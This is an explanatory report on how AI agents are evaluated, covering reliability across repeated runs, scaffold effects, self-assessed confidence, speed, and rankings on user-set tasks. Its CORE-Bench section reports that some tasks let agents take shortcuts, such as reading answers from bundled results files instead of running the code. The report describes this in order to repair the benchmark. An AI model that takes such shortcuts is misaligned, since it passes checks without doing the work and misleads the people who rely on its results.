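An agent's success rate usually comes from a single run with one scaffold. It doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again, how long it took, whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or how well it handles requests that people write for themselves. Researchers have measured all of these. The best recent agents are fast and fairly consistent on short desktop tasks, but many agents judge their own work poorly, and changing the scaffold can nearly halve a model's score.

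### Reproducing scientific papers

In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results. It gets the code, the data and a file of introductory notes, but no instructions for setting up the software. It has to install what the code needs, find the right script, run it and answer questions about the output. In one task, it has to identify which group in a heart study had the highest median "cardiac concentricity". The 45 original tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

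Once an agent had scored close to 100%, researchers reviewed records of agents' runs, using AI models to flag suspicious steps and checking failures by hand. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong answer keys and tasks that nobody could solve. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file that came with the code instead of running the code.

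Such faults are hard to find while agents are weak. An agent that can't install the software never reaches the point where a wrong answer key matters, so its failure doesn't reveal the error. Errors can lower a score and shortcuts can raise it, so a near-perfect result on the original tasks was weak evidence that agents could do the work.

The team removed or repaired the faulty tasks, added ten new ones and tested 20 set-ups on the resulting 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all 39 with one scaffold, and five other set-ups completed 38 (97.4%). The high scores therefore didn't depend on the shortcuts the team had found.

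Twelve set-ups of OpenAI's Codex also scored between 84% and 100% on 19 tasks from a different mix of fields: ten from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. This suggests that the skill carries over to other fields, though the selection of tasks may have helped. In its last round of checks, the team looked for faults in tasks that Codex had failed, and removed five. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but looking for them only among the failures tends to raise scores. An agent that completed all 19 remaining tasks might have completed only 79% of the 24 tasks in place before that round.

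### One model in two scaffolds

GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort completed 94.9% of the 39 corrected tasks when run in Codex, but 51.3% when run in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold.

The heart study shows how this can happen. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 missed the right script, which was one folder deeper than it searched, and took its answer from an unrelated notebook that used a different dataset. In Codex, GPT-5.4 found that the script pointed to folders the model couldn't use, so it redirected the script to its own working folder and ran the original analysis.

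GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of its Codex runs. Across models, reading the answer from a figure worked 93% of the time after the code had run cleanly, but only 47% when the agent had abandoned the original code.

Opus 4.6 got a perfect score with CORE-Agent but completed only 82.1% of the tasks with OpenCode, so CORE-Agent isn't simply a bad scaffold. A company that builds a model into its own product therefore can't assume the model will match its published score.

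Equal scores can also hide different abilities. Opus 4.5 completed 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so it failed only one task in both.

### Stated confidence

The team ran five GPT models in Codex five more times each and asked them after each task how confident they were. The models passed 93% of the time on average, but their mean stated confidence was 32.1%.

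No agent seemed to do better than random guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so low confidence didn't seem to be a useful warning that a task had failed. Confidence fell as more commands failed along the way, but failed commands didn't predict a wrong final answer. An agent may hit several installation errors, fix them all and still doubt a correct result.

### A small trial with people

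The same paper describes a randomised trial of whether agents help people reproduce research. Five people with master's degrees in data science worked on 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five with Codex running GPT-5.4 and five without generative AI but with web search. Two or three people attempted each paper, with at least one attempt under each condition. Each of the 50 sessions had a three-hour limit.

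Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true speed-up may be larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after the person started it.

All five participants had co-written the paper and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have affected how they worked. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have had better documentation than most. The team also chose only results it expected to need less than 45 minutes of computing.

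The trial had no verified answers, so it shows that people finished faster with an agent, but not that their results were as accurate.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

That figure is realistic for five different tasks drawn at random from a benchmark. It can be far too low for five attempts at the same task, because an agent that has done a task once can often do it again.

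In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks at low reasoning effort. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never, for a success rate of 87.2% across all attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra would have completed about half of the tasks all five times, but it did so on 84%.

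Astra therefore failed mostly the same tasks each time. Some of the six tasks may be beyond it, and others may have faulty graders. In either case, a user could learn which tasks not to give the agent, which makes these failures easier to plan for than random ones.

Princeton's reliability study also ran each agent five times, on GAIA's public questions. For each question, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures what it calls outcome consistency as

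consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that were correct. A question that the agent always gets right, or always gets wrong, scores 1. Four correct runs out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The agent's overall consistency is the average across questions.

The most accurate agent, which averages 79.2%, has a consistency of 0.84 on the project's results page, *Benchmark: GAIA*. The formula implies that it answered roughly 17 to 25% of the questions correctly in some of its five runs but not in others, and between 59 and 74% correctly in all five.

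| Agent | Success on one attempt | Same task, all five attempts | Five different tasks, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical agent with independent attempts | 90% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 87% | 84% | 50% |
| Most accurate Princeton agent, GAIA | 79% | 59 to 74% | 31% |

The Princeton team concludes that reliability on GAIA barely improved across two years of models. This sounds worse for users than it is, because an agent can score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same questions. The least accurate agent listed answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly, yet its consistency is also 0.84. It can have answered at most 12.9% of the questions correctly in all five runs, while the best agent did so for at least 59%.

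Wording is a bigger concern. When the team reworded each question in five ways that kept its meaning, the most accurate agent's success rate fell nine points to about 70%, or 88% of its original rate. Another agent, which answered 73.3% of the original questions correctly, kept 96% of its success rate.

Agents also differ in how well they judge their own answers, and the most accurate agent isn't the best at it. If we compare one of its correct answers with one of its wrong ones, the correct answer has the higher stated confidence only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. For a less accurate agent, which scores 68.5%, the figure is 80%.

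### How many steps agents take and where the time goes

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) measures agents' efficiency by comparing the number of steps they take with the fewest a person would need. Two computer science graduate students worked out a short route through each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, checked each other's work and confirmed that the grader accepted the result. The average route ranges from 2.8 actions in the image editor GIMP to 13.2 in the spreadsheet program.

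The paper's main finding is that the leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. That isn't a plain ratio of step counts, however. It comes from an efficiency score:

efficiency score = (average of r × h ÷ a over all tasks) × (1 − w ÷ S)

Here r is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, h is the number of steps a person needs, and a is the number the agent takes. The last factor penalizes wasted effort, where w is the average number of steps on failed tasks and S is the step budget.

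The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks and had an efficiency score of 15.6%, a ratio of 2.7. The 4.3 comes from a stricter version of the score, which counts several actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same view of the screen.

The score penalizes failed tasks, so 2.7 overstates how many extra steps the agent took on tasks it completed. If Agent S2 typically used half of its budget before failing, it needed about 1.3 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed.

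The delays were real all the same. Abhyankar and colleagues cite an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they think should take a person under 30 seconds. They timed two scaffolds on 39 tasks to see where the time went:

| Activity | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next step | 53% | 75% |
| Reviewing the last action | 34% | |
| Choosing between possible plans | | 23% |
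| Finding where to click | 4% | 2% |
| Taking screenshots and operating the computer | 3% | 1% |

Agent S2 spent most of the remaining time looking up information. Calls to large models made the agents slow, and those calls took longer as a task went on because each prompt included the history of all earlier steps. A late step could take three times as long as an early one.

Inaccurate clicking made this worse. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 repeatedly chose the right action but clicked in the wrong part of the window, and these loops wasted 72 of its 100 steps.

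No study appears to have measured 2026 agents against these shortest routes, but Aggarwal and colleagues did time the agents, using the same virtual machines and software for each. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8%, including partial credit. OSWorld's student testers took a median of 112 seconds.

The comparison is rough because the students' median covers all 369 tasks and Astra's mean covers 50, chosen from those that don't depend on the internet. Still, at least the fastest agents no longer take minutes on short tasks that people finish in seconds.

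Astra averaged 19 actions per task, more than the average shortest route in any single application. It made up for this by sending the actions in about six batches per task. The model still accounted for about 76 of the 89.5 seconds.

Agents with the same score can differ widely in speed and cost. At maximum effort, the open model Kimi K3 matched the 89.6% that Astra scored at high effort, but took 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score of 91.6% at $0.11 per task, compared with $0.71 for Astra.

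Less reasoning doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Its score also rose from 33.6% at low effort to 57.6% at medium.

### When people set the tasks

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people test agents on their own tasks instead of a benchmark's. A user sets up a desktop and writes a request, and two unnamed agents attempt it on identical virtual machines. The user then watches recordings of both runs, marks whether each was correct and votes for the better one.

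Wang and colleagues, who include several of OSWorld's creators, collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after filtering. The votes came from 1,058 users, 821 of whom were paid. All 12 agents dated from 2025 or earlier.

Several agents ranked differently on Arena than on OSWorld. The table shows their OSWorld scores and the share of their Arena runs that users judged correct. The OSWorld scores are for the tasks as repaired in July 2025, except for UI-TARS-1.5, whose score predates the repair.

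| Agent | OSWorld | Judged correct in the Arena | Votes | Place in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | 60.8% | 41.8% | 110 | 5th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 52.0% | 416 | 1st |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 40.3% | 49.9% | 533 | 3rd |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% | 52.3% | 507 | 2nd |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | 38.5% | 109 | 6th |
| Operator | 31.3% | 37.4% | 511 | 4th |

CoAct-1 fell the furthest. It led Claude Sonnet 4 by 17 points on OSWorld but trailed it by 10 in the Arena. Its Arena score of 41.8% is based on only 110 votes and could be off by about nine points in either direction, so its exact rank is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain the loss of a 17-point lead.

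The smaller changes are less certain. In the Arena, Operator ranks above UI-TARS-1.5 in the paper's comparison chart but below it on the paper's leaderboard.

Wang and colleagues give two main reasons for the changes. People's requests cover a wider range of tasks than OSWorld does and are often vague or open-ended. Users also judge both the final state of the machine and how the agent got there. They sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request, made some progress or tried to correct its mistakes.

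CoAct-1 often ran code for tasks that would have been easier with a few clicks, and its errors didn't show on the screen. Its low rating may come partly from having users watch recordings, which don't show successful code at work either.

Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This fits the idea that vague requests need clarification, though better agents may simply be better at choosing when to ask. When both agents were correct, users didn't consistently prefer the faster one. They might have cared more about speed if they had been waiting for results on their own computers.

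Every agent in the table except CoAct-1 has a higher success rate in the Arena than on OSWorld, so the Arena doesn't show that people's own tasks are generally harder. The rates may be higher because users forgive small errors that a program would reject. The ratings also predate any verified OSWorld score above the students', so they can't show how today's best agents handle people's own requests.

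### How much a human-level score says about delegated work

A human-level score can mean that an agent is skilled at short, well-specified tasks. Sceptics can accept this and still consider the score a weak guide to how well the agent would do the work that people would delegate to it.

The evidence that agents have real skill is now strong. CORE-Bench scores stayed near the maximum after the team removed the known shortcuts, and they remained high in other fields. Astra got nearly the same results in every OSWorld run and worked about as fast as the students. Luck can't explain these results, although familiarity with OSWorld's public tasks might have helped.

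The sceptics' best evidence is that agents do worse when conditions that a benchmark keeps fixed are changed. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in a different scaffold, and the best Princeton agent on GAIA scored about nine points lower when the questions were reworded. CoAct-1 lost its lead when people chose the tasks. The best agents fully complete fewer than half of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

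Some of the sceptics' evidence is now dated. The fastest agents are largely free of the slowness that Abhyankar and colleagues measured. The CORE-Bench trial also suggests that agents can save time on real research papers, at least when a person can step in.

Poor self-assessment is a harder problem for anyone who wants to delegate work. An agent with a 93% success rate gets about seven of every 100 tasks wrong. If its stated confidence doesn't help identify those seven, the user has to check all 100 or accept the errors. Checking is easy when the task was to duplicate two slides, but checking a scientific result can mean running the whole analysis again.
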